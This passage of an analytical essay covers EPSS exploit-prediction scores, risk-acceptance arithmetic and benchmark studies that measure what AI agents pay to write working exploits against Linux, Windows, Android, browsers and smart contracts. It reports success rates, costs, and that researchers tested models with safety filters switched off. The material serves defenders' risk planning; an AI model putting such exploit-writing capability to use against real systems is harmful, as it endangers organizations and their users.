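An EPSS score is the chance that attackers will try to use a flaw anywhere on the internet, not against a particular organization. *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part*, by EPSS's makers at Empirical Security, points out that the model has no information about what an organization runs, which systems attackers can reach or what protections are in place. (Empirical Security sells models that do include this.) EPSS also doesn't estimate the harm from an attack.

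To get p, an organization has to multiply the score by the chance that attackers who use the flaw will reach the organization and succeed. Suppose a flaw scores 10%, attackers who use it would try it on about one in 20 exposed organizations within the month, and half of those attempts would work. The organization's probability for the month is then 0.25%. It would be far lower on a server that accepts input only from one internal account. Two organizations with the same flaw can therefore correctly make opposite decisions about whether to fix it.

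The score is usually too high as an estimate of p, but it can also miss a rise in p. The training data record whether the sensors logged an attack on a given day, not how many victims the attackers tried. Suppose AI lowers the cost per target, and criminals who used to try one exposed organization in 20 now try half of them. Each organization's risk has risen tenfold, but the EPSS score may hardly change because attackers were already targeting the flaw somewhere.

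The sensors also miss some attacks, because most sit at the edge of office networks and detect only attacks for which someone has written a pattern. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that the sensors are less suited to detecting attacks on industrial equipment, medical devices and other connected hardware. Zhuo and colleagues expect AI agents to make such devices worth attacking when they have been neglected. If they are right, some of the new attacks will happen where sensors are sparse, and retraining on sensor data will do little to improve the model's predictions of them.

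### Coverage, effort and efficiency

Jacobs and colleagues judge a patching rule by three quantities. Effort is the share of all flaws that the rule selects for fixing. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the rule selects. Efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. If attackers exploit 40 of 1,000 flaws, and a rule selects 60 flaws, including 28 of those 40, its effort is 6%, its coverage 70% and its efficiency 47%.

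Fixing every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7 or above gives good coverage but takes a great deal of work. The EPSS thresholds below reach the same coverage with about an eighth of that work. The version 4 figures come from Empirical Security, as reported in an engineer's essay, *on claude mythos and the future of security*. The 2022 efficiency figures follow from counts reported by Jacobs and colleagues.

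| Test | Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3, December 2022 | CVSS 7 or above | 58.1% | 82.1% | about 6% |
| Version 3, December 2022 | EPSS 8.8% or above | 7.3% | about 82% | about 47% |
| Version 4 | CVSS 7 or above | 50.7% | 74.7% | 5.9% |
| Version 4 | EPSS 5.5% or above | 5.9% | 74.7% | 47.3% |

EPSS's makers produced all of these figures, and they measure success against the kind of sensor data that the model learns from. The 2022 test also rewards fairly easy forecasts. Sensors logged attacks on almost 8,000 CVEs in December 2022 alone, compared with 12,243 in the previous six and a half years combined, so most of that month's attacks must have reused flaws that attackers had used before. Someone who leaves a flaw unfixed mostly wants to know about the first attack on it, which is harder to predict.

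### Version 5 and fixed thresholds

Version 5 came out on June 15, 2026, and scores more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* measures how well each version ranks attacked flaws above the rest, on a scale where a perfect ranking gets 1 and random guessing gets about 0.025. On data from May 4, 2026, version 4 got 0.514 and version 5 got 0.633, a 23% improvement. The company credits better modeling, better exploit-code data and a new calibration. It doesn't separate the effects of these changes from the benefit of learning from more recent attacks, so we can't tell from the improvement how quickly version 4 had gone out of date.

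The new calibration changed some scores substantially overnight. The website cvelogic tracks each CVE's score over time, and its page *CVE-2026-5213* shows a rise from 0.04% to 0.71% on release day. Its pages for CVE-2026-3549, CVE-2026-5613, CVE-2026-5849 and CVE-2026-5839 show similar jumps, while the score of CVE-2026-9513 fell.

| CVE | Before June 15 | On June 15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
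| CVE-2026-5213 | 0.04% | 0.71% | about 18 times higher |
| CVE-2026-3549 | 0.03% | 0.49% | about 16 times higher |
| CVE-2026-5613 | 0.09% | 0.69% | about 8 times higher |
| CVE-2026-5849 | 0.08% | 0.63% | about 8 times higher |
| CVE-2026-5839 | 0.03% | 0.20% | about 7 times higher |
| CVE-2026-9513 | 4.84% | 1.06% | about a fifth of the old score |

These six flaws show how the change can alter which flaws exceed a fixed threshold, though they can't show how scores moved across the whole catalogue. An organization that fixes everything above 0.5% would have added three of them to its work on June 15. One with a threshold of 2% would have dropped CVE-2026-9513. Higher thresholds are less sensitive to changes near zero. The alert script in *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* (Mertens, 2026) labels flaws as medium risk from 10%, high from 50% and critical from 90%, and all six count as low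 both before and after the change.

According to Empirical Security's *EPSS*, the previous upgrade, from version 3 to version 4, also changed how much work a given threshold requires, probably because the makers had added thousands of vulnerabilities that ransomware and other malware use. The company says the change was unintentional, since the probabilities depend on which attacks the training data include.

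The 18-fold jump in the EPSS score of CVE-2026-5213 on a Monday in June corrected an estimate, and an organization should not read it as evidence that AI has made attacks more likely. But if the new score is more accurate, anyone who accepted the flaw based on the old one underestimated p, and an acceptance with a break-even multiplier of 10 no longer holds. A risk acceptance that cites an EPSS score should therefore state the date and model version, and a new version should trigger a recalculation. Organizations can also choose a fixed share of flaws, such as the 5% with the highest scores, which keeps the workload steady when a new version comes out but hides a real rise in attacks.

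### From 30 days to the life of an acceptance

A risk acceptance often lasts a year, while the score covers 30 days. If the score stays at 0.5% and each period is independent of the others, the chance of at least one attack over twelve periods is

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹² ≈ 5.8%

Under the same assumptions, the change in CVE-2026-5213's score raises its estimated probability of exploitation over a year from about 0.5% to 8.2%. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) also extends EPSS to a year to compare it with other scoring systems, and describes the assumption that the score stays constant as naive.

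The assumption can make the yearly estimate too low or too high. It may be too low because the score can rise during the year if someone publishes an exploit. It may be too high because flaws with the same score are not all alike. Suppose one in ten of the flaws scored 0.5% really has a 5% chance of attack in each period and the rest have none. The average over one period is still 0.5%, but the average over the year is 4.6%, because repeated attacks fall on the same few flaws. For a backlog, 5.8% is a reasonable but imprecise planning figure.

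NIST published a proposal in May 2025 that applies this arithmetic to the past. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, estimate the probability that someone has already observed an attack on a flaw. They take the EPSS score at the start of each 30-day window since the flaw first got a score and combine them:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

Here e₁ to eₙ are the scores for the windows. If the last window is incomplete, its score is reduced in proportion. One of the paper's examples is CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in a WordPress plugin called SupportCandy. Over 20 windows its score never went above 0.16 and mostly stayed near 0.05, yet the combined probability was 0.70. Someone looking only at the current score would have considered the flaw fairly safe.

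The formula gives a lower bound because, according to Mell and Spring, the developers of EPSS deliberately exclude past exploitation from the inputs. The developers found that including it made the model worse at forecasting new attacks. Scores are therefore too low for flaws that attackers have already used, and evidence of exploitation should override the score, according to the EPSS documentation. However, Jacobs and colleagues list membership of CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) among the inputs to version 3, so the exclusion isn't complete.

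Mell and Spring suggest giving each flaw the highest of three values: its EPSS score, its LEV value, and 1 if it is on a KEV list. They warn that LEV's margin of error is unknown, because nobody has published the exploitation data needed to test it. Even with a cutoff of 0.1, a LEV list included no more than 60% of the flaws in CISA's KEV list. An organization reviewing old acceptances can still use LEV to find, with little effort, flaws that had modest scores for a long time. But LEV inherits any error in the old EPSS scores, so a history that combines several versions of EPSS will mix their calibrations.

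### The dispute over learning from the past

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), published the same week, recommends that organizations patch everything on CISA's KEV list immediately and then everything above an EPSS threshold of their choice. The EPSS step matters because the KEV list included only 5.9% of the CVEs that sensors detected attackers using in the December 2022 test.

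Anthropic doesn't say what the threshold should be. The defender's rule implies that it should vary between systems, since a flaw on a customer database is worth fixing at a much lower probability of exploitation than the same flaw on a test machine. Anthropic's guidance also recommends patching internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available, and warns that AI models are good at turning a patch into an exploit.

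Ramy Houssaini, chief cyber solutions officer at Cloudflare, told CSO Online that EPSS and CVSS are both "fundamentally outdated". He argued that EPSS relies on 30 days of old data while AI has cut the time to build an exploit to minutes, so organizations should turn to real-time defense, which Cloudflare sells. He is wrong about the 30 days, which is the length of the forecast. Version 3 learned from a year of attacks. But his main point stands, because a model trained on the flaws attackers chose when exploits were expensive may not predict which ones they will choose now that exploits are cheap.

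Michael Roytman, an author of EPSS and co-founder of Empirical Security, compared the model to a weather forecast, which tells people when to carry an umbrella. Unlike the weather, attackers can react to the forecast, because the scores are public. If most defenders fix the flaws with high scores, the ones with low scores become more attractive. The makers also address this by retraining the model. Empirical Security (2026) said it trained version 5 partly with the "Mythos crisis" in mind. But the last two gaps between versions were two years and fifteen months, so if attackers change their choices soon after a release, the model could go uncorrected for a long time.

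Retraining handles one kind of change well and another badly. Suppose EPSS gives 100 flaws a score of 10% and another 900 a score of 0.5%. It then predicts attacks on 10 flaws in the first group and 4.5 in the second.

| | Attacked, of the 100 high-scoring flaws | Attacked, of the 900 low-scoring flaws | Share of attacked flaws that had low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast is right | 10 | 4.5 | 31% |
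| Attacks double everywhere | 20 | 9 | 31% |
| Attackers choose different flaws | 5 | 9.5 | 66% |

If attacks double everywhere, the makers can double the scores. The order of the flaws stays the same, and organizations only need to patch further down the list. If attackers choose different flaws, the makers can make the averages right again by adjusting the scores to 5% for the top 100 and about 1.1% for the other 900. But the new scores don't show which nine or ten of those 900 flaws will be attacked. Fixing the top 100 then covers 34% of the attacked flaws, down from 69%, and the model can't do better without new signals.

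AI could well cause the second kind of change. Cheaper exploit-writing most affects flaws without a public exploit, and these tend to have low scores because published code is one of the model's main indicators of how much effort an attack takes. If Florêncio and Herley's theory is right, however, attackers would leave most of the new exploits unused and the ranking would remain accurate.

### Tests against real attacks

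Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, goes further than Houssaini and argues that the ranking has already failed. The paper is mainly about the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main obligations start in December 2027. The act requires manufacturers to assess risks, handle vulnerabilities and supply updates, but it doesn't require products to be free of flaws. Mayoral-Vilches, who works at the robot security company Alias Robotics, thinks the act can handle a surge in newly discovered flaws as long as manufacturers can tell which to fix first. He doubts that they can, and in Appendix C he tests the scores they would use.

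The test covers 1,632 flaws from the European Union's list of exploited vulnerabilities, all but four of which are also on CISA's list. It compares each flaw's EPSS score on July 1, 2026 with the time from the flaw's publication to its addition to the EU list. A negative correlation would mean that higher scores went with faster exploitation. For flaws published after 2021 the correlation was +0.15, so those with higher scores tended to take slightly longer to reach the list. Of those exploited within a day of publication, 42% had scores below 10%.

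This is weak evidence that EPSS fails. EPSS is meant to separate flaws that attackers use from flaws that they ignore, and the test can't show whether it does, because every flaw tested was already on the list. EPSS also doesn't forecast how soon after publication attacks will begin. And the scores date from after the attacks. Mayoral-Vilches says that this should make EPSS look better, because scores rise once attacks begin, but the timing can also produce the positive correlation by itself. A flaw published in May 2026 can't have taken more than two months to reach the list, and it has had little time to gather the exploit code and mentions that raise a score. An older flaw may have both a long delay and a high score, regardless of how well EPSS predicts attacks.

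A fair test of EPSS uses scores from before the attacks became known. SCADA StrangeLove's *EPSS, KEV, and the Joy of Predicting the Past* (2025) looked at the 245 flaws that CISA added to its list in 2025. About 17% had no score at the time. A threshold of 1% would have caught about a third of the 245, and a threshold of 10% about a fifth. These figures are rough, because the post elsewhere puts the share missed at the 10% threshold at half, not about four-fifths. Some misses were unavoidable, because attackers exploit zero-days before the flaws have a CVE, which EPSS needs to assign a score.

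*EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* (Netzer, 2026) followed 22 of the 122 flaws that CISA listed between October 2025 and March 2026. The median change in score was 121 times larger after listing than before, and all 22 scores jumped two days after the listing. This suggests that the listing itself drove much of the rise, as one would expect if CISA's list remains an input to EPSS. The sample is small, and Netzer works for Nucleus, which sells a rival rating. Even so, the results are a reason for teams not to wait for a rising score before they act.

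The most careful comparison gives a mixed result. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, reconstructed each CVE's CVSS and EPSS scores as they stood 30 days after publication. They selected the 5% of flaws that each system ranked highest, then counted how many of the flaws CISA listed in the following 180 days were in each selection. For flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, EPSS caught 16 of the 40 that CISA listed and CVSS caught 5. For the first quarter of 2026, EPSS caught 3 of 11 and CVSS caught 4.

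CVSS scores have so few possible values that the 5% cutoff fell among flaws tied at 9.8. In 2025, the tie-breaking rule decided 1,678 of the 1,919 places above the cutoff. Even with the most favorable choice among the tied flaws, CVSS would have caught 9 listed flaws that year, well behind EPSS. In early 2026, either system could have come out ahead, depending on how the ties were broken. The two systems together missed more than half of the listed flaws in each period.

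Some of the forecasts were useful. The EPSS score of CVE-2025-68613 rose from 3.5% a week after publication to 63.8% after 30 days, almost two months before CISA listed it. Over the same weeks, its CVSS score fell from 9.9 to 8.8 because the comparison switched to a rating from NIST, so CVSS no longer selected it.

### The sign that the ranking is failing

If AI leads attackers to choose different flaws, a growing share of newly exploited flaws will have had low EPSS scores the day before anyone knew of an attack. A general rise in attacks does not change this share, as the worked example shows, so the share can be used to tell the two apart. It should be calculated from the KEV lists of CISA or VulnCheck, which also draw on reports from outside the sensor networks, because an error in the sensor data could otherwise go unnoticed.

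The share of exploited flaws with low EPSS scores was already high, so its trend matters more than its level. By SCADA StrangeLove's count, about two-thirds of the flaws that CISA listed in 2025 scored below 1% or had no score. Flaws without a score should be counted separately, since no ranking could have caught them. "Low" should be defined by rank, such as falling outside the top 5% of all scores, because a new version of EPSS can move hundreds of flaws across a fixed percentage threshold in one day.

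Martinuz and Ceravolo found that in 2025 EPSS missed 60% of the flaws that CISA later listed as exploited, and in early 2026 it missed 73%. The increase is weak evidence that EPSS is getting worse, because the 2026 figure comes from only 11 flaws. If the true miss rate had stayed at 60%, a result at least as bad would still occur about 30% of the time. Both figures are also for version 4, so the comparison doesn't show how well version 5 performs. Reliably detecting a rise from 60% to 73% would take about 200 flaws in each period, which is most of a year of CISA's listings.

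A single organization will see far too few attacks to measure this itself. O'Reilly's *Predict, Don't Enumerate* recommends that security teams report predicted and observed exploitation to their boards side by side, and the same comparison for the whole catalogue would be even more useful. VulnCheck's list should show a change sooner than CISA's because it is much longer, with 4,599 CVEs by the count in *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*.

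## Laboratory tests of what an AI-written exploit costs

Since 2024, researchers have given AI agents publicly known flaws to exploit and recorded the cost. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line, and work through a task without a person directing each step. The recorded cost is the fee for using the model. For an attacker who starts from a flaw somebody else has found, this fee makes up most of F, the fixed cost in the attacker's rule.

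Papers often report the cost of an average attempt or an average success. An attacker also pays for the attempts that fail, so the more useful figure is

cost per exploit = average cost of an attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

### Simple flaws for a few dollars

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten language models on 14 CVEs and one database attack from an academic paper. The agents could read the CVE's description, browse the web and run commands, and the team judged by hand whether each attack had worked. OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%), and the other nine models exploited none. Without the description, GPT-4 exploited only one.

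The 87% success rate counts a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time and cost $3.52 on average, or $8.80 per success, but some of those successes were repeats on the same flaw. Five attempts on all 15 flaws would cost $264, or about $20 for each of the 13 flaws GPT-4 exploited. An attacker who stopped after the first success on each flaw would pay less.

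Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, used a much larger sample. Agents in their system, CVE-Genie, rebuild the vulnerable software, write an exploit and write a program to check that the exploit works. Using OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, the system reproduced 428 (51%) of 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, at an average of $2.77 per CVE. If that average includes the failures, each reproduced flaw cost about $5.40. But the team tried up to three times on the flaws it failed to reproduce, and in an earlier trial a failure cost as much as $4. If the average leaves out the repeated attempts, the cost per reproduced flaw could be nearer $14.

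CVE-Genie counted a flaw as reproduced if the exploit triggered it, which often falls far short of taking over a machine. For a flaw in a library that reads database queries, crashing the library was enough. But 231 of the 428 flaws had no published exploit, so CVE-Genie did more than copy existing work.

*FORGE* used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 603 of the same CVEs, at $1.50 each. By its own scale of success, it made at least some progress on 182 of the 287 flaws in its sample that CVE-Genie had failed to reproduce. An organization therefore can't treat one system's failure as evidence that a flaw is safe.

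Memory-corruption flaws, in which an attacker makes a program overwrite its own memory, made up about 3% of CVE-Genie's set, and FORGE excluded them. Writing exploits for these flaws has traditionally taken the most expert labor, so AI could change F the most for them.

### Claude Mythos Preview on operating systems and browsers

In April 2026 Anthropic published a first test of Claude Mythos Preview on known flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*, the model examined 100 flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system and classified 40 as potentially exploitable. For more than half of those 40, it then wrote exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. One exploit took less than a day and cost less than $2,000, but that cost may not be typical because the exploit was one of two that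 Anthropic described in detail.

A second test, described in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel from January and February 2026. The model received the compiled software from before and after each patch, along with Microsoft's short public notice, and had three attempts per flaw. An exploit succeeded if a program started by an ordinary user gained full control of a fresh machine. A second model checked that it had done so through the intended flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on 8 of the 21 for $15,700, an average of about $2,000 per exploit. The team reports another $2,200 for an earlier stage, in which the model only had to crash the machine. If the $15,700 excludes that amount, the average was about $2,240.

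Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed the machine through 13 of those 14, and gained full control through one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. A crash gives an attacker far less than full control, so this doesn't show that the ratings were mostly wrong. But Microsoft made them with human attackers in mind, and an organization that left a Windows flaw unfixed because of such a rating should reconsider.

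The same team tested 18 flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript on web pages. Mythos Preview wrote eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. The team did not report what these exploits cost.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome, with the engine's usual defenses switched on. The researchers gave the models the patch for each flaw and measured how far each model got toward running its own code. Mythos Preview succeeded in running its own code on 18 flaws. Its attempts cost $203.93 each on average, and with three attempts per flaw the total was about $25,000, or $1,400 for each exploited flaw. None of the eight models then available to the public succeeded in the main test. GPT-5.5 did so once, when the researchers ran it in OpenAI's own coding tool.

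Criminals could not simply buy this ability at these prices, because Anthropic limited the model's release. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites the model's skill at building exploits as one of Anthropic's main reasons for doing so.

### Newer and more accessible models

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test, covering 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The agent gets an input that triggers a flaw and must turn it into an attack that runs the attacker's code. To prove success, it must retrieve a secret that only such an attack can reach. A second agent then checks that it used the intended flaw. The main setting turns off the standard defenses that make memory flaws harder to exploit.

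In May 2026, with two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. GPT-5.5 spent an average of $34.55 per flaw across all 898, for a total of about $31,000, or $259 per exploit. Its average for the flaws it exploited was $23, so leaving out the failures would understate the cost of an exploit by a factor of about eleven.

By November, newer models had been tested on a slightly smaller set of 869 flaws, with six hours for each. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *DoGNAVY-Exploit* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 293 and Claude Mythos 5 exploited 247, while GPT-5.5 exploited 129 under the same rules. GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $147 per flaw attempted, or $436 per successful exploit, compared with $239 per exploit for GPT-5.5.

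The better model's exploits were therefore more expensive on average. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 164 more flaws than GPT-5.5 for about $97,000 more, or roughly $590 for each additional flaw. Some of the extra money went to failed attempts, but the average probably rose because the additional flaws were harder to exploit. Newer models lower the price of exploits that AI could already write, and they can also exploit flaws that earlier models could not, for a few hundred dollars each. The second effect matters more to an organization that left a flaw unfixed because it looked too hard to attack.

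Wang, Guo and colleagues also tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. With an ordinary coding tool, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 exploited 130 of the 869 flaws, about as many as GPT-5.5. The researchers then built DoGNAVY-Exploit, a system in which several agents try different approaches at once and receive expert advice at each stage. With this system, GLM-5.3 exploited 157 of 485 flaws at $20.91 per flaw attempted, or $65 per successful exploit. The earlier model GLM-5.2 exploited 79 of 225 at $4.80 per flaw, or $14 per exploit.

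The team's security experts chose those 485 and 225 flaws from the full set. If they left out hard ones, the reported costs are too low. The paper's more cautious calculation assumes that the system would have failed on every flaw it didn't try. It gives $116 per exploit for GLM-5.3 and $53 for GLM-5.2, both less than half the $239 for GPT-5.5.

Open-weight models matter because attackers can download them and run them without the safety filters that companies can put on their own services. Wang, Schiller and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 under a program for approved researchers that turns off OpenAI's safety filters. When they switched the filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt under the standard instructions.

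Shehada and Qian (2026), in *Aftershock*, come closest to copying what an attacker would do. Android phones run a version of the Linux kernel, and a fix often appears in Linux months before it reaches the phones. Their pipeline, which uses only commercially available models, reads public Linux fixes, picks out those likely to matter on Android and tries to write an exploit. The attack had to start from an ordinary app and gain full control of the system with the phone's normal defenses running.

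Of 152 candidate flaws from 33 months of fixes, the agents triggered 38 and wrote working exploits for 17. Successful cases took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and cost a median of $321, which excludes spending on failures. If each of the 21 flaws that the agents triggered but could not exploit had cost as much as a success, the cost would be about $720 per working exploit. If all 152 candidates had cost that much, it would be about $2,900.

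Only 3 of the 17 flaws appeared in Google's monthly Android security bulletins during the study period. An organization that relies on the bulletins to decide which phones need updating would not have known about the other 14.

Some software comes without source code, which makes a patch harder to read. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave agents only the compiled programs from before and after a fix, for 100 flaws in 53 projects. GPT-5.6 triggered the right flaw in 88 cases and exploited 20. Claude Opus 5 exploited six, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 exploited none. On a sample of 20 flaws, GPT-5.6 exploited 10% with only the old version and 25% with both versions. Releasing a patch therefore helps an attacker even when the maker keeps the source code private, although GPT-5.6 still failed to exploit four out of five flaws in the full set.

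### Which flaws, and whose average

The cost per exploit can depend more on the choice of flaws than on the choice of model. Wang, Guo and colleagues ran the same system with the same model, GLM-5.3, on a selection of 40 flaws. It exploited 30 of them at $8.61 per flaw tried, or about $11 per exploit, compared with $65 per exploit on the 485 flaws.

Most of the ways researchers select flaws for these tests make exploits look cheap. They need software they can install and run, so they favor open-source projects, and Fang and colleagues dropped any flaw they couldn't reproduce. CVE-Genie reproduced 73% of the flaws in programming libraries but only 18% of those in desktop applications. A cost of $5 per exploit is therefore weak evidence of what it would cost to exploit a flaw in an organization's accounting package.

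Some choices have the opposite effect. Wang, Schiller and colleagues included flaws that may be impossible to exploit, and every failure on one of those raises the average cost. They also gave each agent a single attempt, while a real attacker could try several models. Across all their experiments, 239 of the 898 flaws were exploited by at least one agent, compared with 157 by the best model alone with a two-hour limit.

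The low cost figures are realistic for a criminal who would accept any way into any company, because they can choose the easy flaws. An organization deciding whether to leave a particular flaw unfixed needs the cost for flaws of that kind, including failed attempts, and the success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on two-thirds of the flaws in the largest test, even with the defenses off.

### Comparison with human labor

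The evidence on what human experts cost is much weaker. Fang and colleagues estimated $25 per exploit by assuming, without timing anyone, that an expert earns $50 an hour and needs half an hour.

Ullah and colleagues cite a project in which 43 people spent 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux, or nearly ten hours per flaw. At $50 an hour, that is about $490 each, but writing an exploit that gives control of the machine takes longer than reproducing a flaw.

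Help Net Security reports that skilled researchers have needed days to weeks for harder exploits. At the same rate of $50 an hour, two working days to four working weeks would cost $800 to $8,000. Specialists probably charge more, so the real cost may be several times higher. Xiao and colleagues mention a 2020 analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 known flaws. That is calendar time, and the attackers may have spent most of it on other things.

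Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit against the current version of V8, even if the flaw is already public. The labor of writing one may cost less than that, because the reward also has to cover the risk of coming second. For some flaws it may cost more, because people who would need more than $10,000 don't take part.

| Test | Model | Flaws exploited | AI cost per exploit, with failures | Human estimate |
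|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, mostly web flaws | GPT-4 | 13 of 15 | $9 to $20 | $25 (assumed) |
| Ullah and colleagues, open-source software | o3 and o4-mini | 428 of 841 | $5 to $14 | $490 (harder flaws, reproduction only) |
| Lee and Brumley, Chrome's V8 | Mythos Preview | 18 of 41 | $1,400 | $10,000 (reward) |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows kernel | Mythos Preview | 8 of 21 | $2,000 to $2,240 | $800 to $8,000 |
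| Wang, Guo and colleagues, mixed set, defenses off | GPT-5.6 Sol | 293 of 869 | $436 | $800 to $8,000 |
| Wang, Guo and colleagues, selected flaws from the same set | GLM-5.3 | 157 of 485 | $65 to $116 | $800 to $8,000 |
| Shehada and Qian, Android kernel | Models on general sale | 17 of 152 | $720 to $2,900 (failures assumed) | $800 to $8,000 |

None of the human figures measures how long people took on the flaws the agents attempted. The AI figures leave out the researchers' work in building the test systems and, for DoGNAVY-Exploit, in writing down expert knowledge. An attacker would do that work once and could then reuse the system on hundreds of flaws.

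The table doesn't support a hundredfold fall in cost on hard targets. In the best-matched pair, V8, the price fell about sevenfold, from $10,000 to $1,400. At the illustrative $80 profit per attempt used earlier, an attacker would need 18 targets instead of 125 to cover the price. For the Windows kernel, $2,000 would also pay for a week of an expert's time at $50 an hour, so an attacker might save little money. An attacker would more clearly save time and scarce skill, because Mythos Preview needed hours, and an attacker can run many copies of a model at once but can't quickly hire more experts.

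### What a working exploit leaves out

An exploit that works once in a laboratory may fail on a machine with a different software version or settings. Lee and Brumley deliberately leave out this problem, along with the work of avoiding security software and keeping access to the machine afterward. Shehada and Qian tested reliability by running each of their 17 exploits ten times on freshly started virtual phones, and the median exploit worked nine times. After the agents adapted some of the exploits to real hardware, 12 of 14 attempts succeeded on Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10. These are good rates, but they come from a small family of phones with well-documented software.

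Built-in defenses greatly reduce the number of flaws that AI models can exploit. Wang, Schiller and colleagues retested the flaws the models had exploited, this time with standard defenses switched on. Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 exploits to 45, and GPT-5.5's fell from 120 to 21. Dividing GPT-5.5's original cost by 21 gives nearly $1,500 per exploit, not counting the cost of the second round. In the test by Wijayadi and colleagues, GPT-5.6 could still exploit only 2 of its 20 flaws once the researchers had turned on standard hardening. An organization that has chosen to leave a memory flaw unfixed should therefore check that these protections are active on the affected system, since some older and embedded software lacks them. The protections don't guarantee safety, because the Android exploits worked with the phone's defenses on.

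Besides those defenses in the software, a company may have staff and monitoring tools looking for intruders, and an attacker who sets off an alarm can lose access before doing any harm. The known-flaw tests by Anthropic and by Lee and Brumley did not require evading detection, so they can't be used to estimate how often an AI-written exploit would get past a watchful defender.

Many of these exploits also require the attacker to have a foothold. The Windows attacks begin from an ordinary user account on the machine, and the Android attacks begin from an app that the victim has installed. To get that foothold, an attacker has to steal a password, fool an employee or use another flaw. This work recurs with every victim, so it belongs to m, the per-target cost, and a cheaper kernel exploit doesn't reduce it. For a flaw of this type, the difficulty of getting a foothold is a stronger reason to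 accept the risk than the difficulty of writing the exploit.

The tests also leave out finding victims and making money from them, and whether criminals use such agents has to be judged from records of real attacks. In most of these experiments, the agent has to retrieve a secret string that the researchers placed on the machine. The string has no value to a thief, so the experiments can't be used to estimate g, the gain from a successful attack. Researchers can measure cost and gain together only where the vulnerable program itself holds money, as some programs on blockchains do.

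## Smart contracts: where the cost and the gain of an attack can both be counted

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so no single bank or company controls it. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. It often holds money and pays it out according to fixed rules. Smart contracts run exchanges, lending markets and other financial services without staff. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) puts the value they hold at more than $100 billion.

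An attacker who finds a flaw in a smart contract can often take the money directly. In November 2025, someone used a rounding error in the trading application Balancer to withdraw more than $120 million of other users' money. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) notes that such losses are often instant and irreversible, whereas the owner of ordinary software can often contain or undo the damage.

Because the ledger is public, researchers can copy it as it stood at a given moment, run an exploit against the copy and see how much money the attacker would have taken. They can then compare that sum with the bill for the AI model, which is most of the attack's cost.

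### What agents could steal

In December 2025 Anthropic published a study by Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who built SCONE-bench, a set of 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent received a contract's source code and had an hour to write a profitable exploit. Ten models, each with eight attempts per contract, together exploited 207 of the contracts (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

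Because some models may have learned about these thefts in training, the researchers also tested models on contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of 34 (56%), for simulated takings of up to $4.6 million. Two of the 19 accounted for 92% of that sum. The researchers also report that simulated takings doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year, but with so much of the money in two contracts, that rate probably reflects when models first managed the largest thefts more than it reflects steady progress.

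The amount stolen depended mainly on how much money the contract held. Among 48 contracts exploited since the start of 2025, none of the researchers' measures of code complexity was meaningfully correlated with the amount stolen. The attacker's thoroughness also mattered. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 also attacked many other places where the same weakness appeared. Better models can therefore raise the gain from an attack as well as lower its cost.

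### A scan that barely paid

Every contract in SCONE-bench has a flaw, so the benchmark can't show whether attacks are profitable. A real attacker also has to pay to search many contracts that have no usable flaw. To include that cost, Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known vulnerabilities. They selected these from 9.4 million contracts on the Binance Smart Chain blockchain, keeping only tokens that people were trading, with public source code and at least $1,000 available on exchanges.

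GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 both found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. The whole scan cost $3,476 with GPT-5, or $1.22 per contract, which left a profit of $218 before any labor costs for setup.

Other people found both flaws independently. For one, a volunteer rescued the money at risk and returned it to its owners. A thief used the other to steal about $1,000, four days after the agent found it.

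### The smallest balance worth scanning

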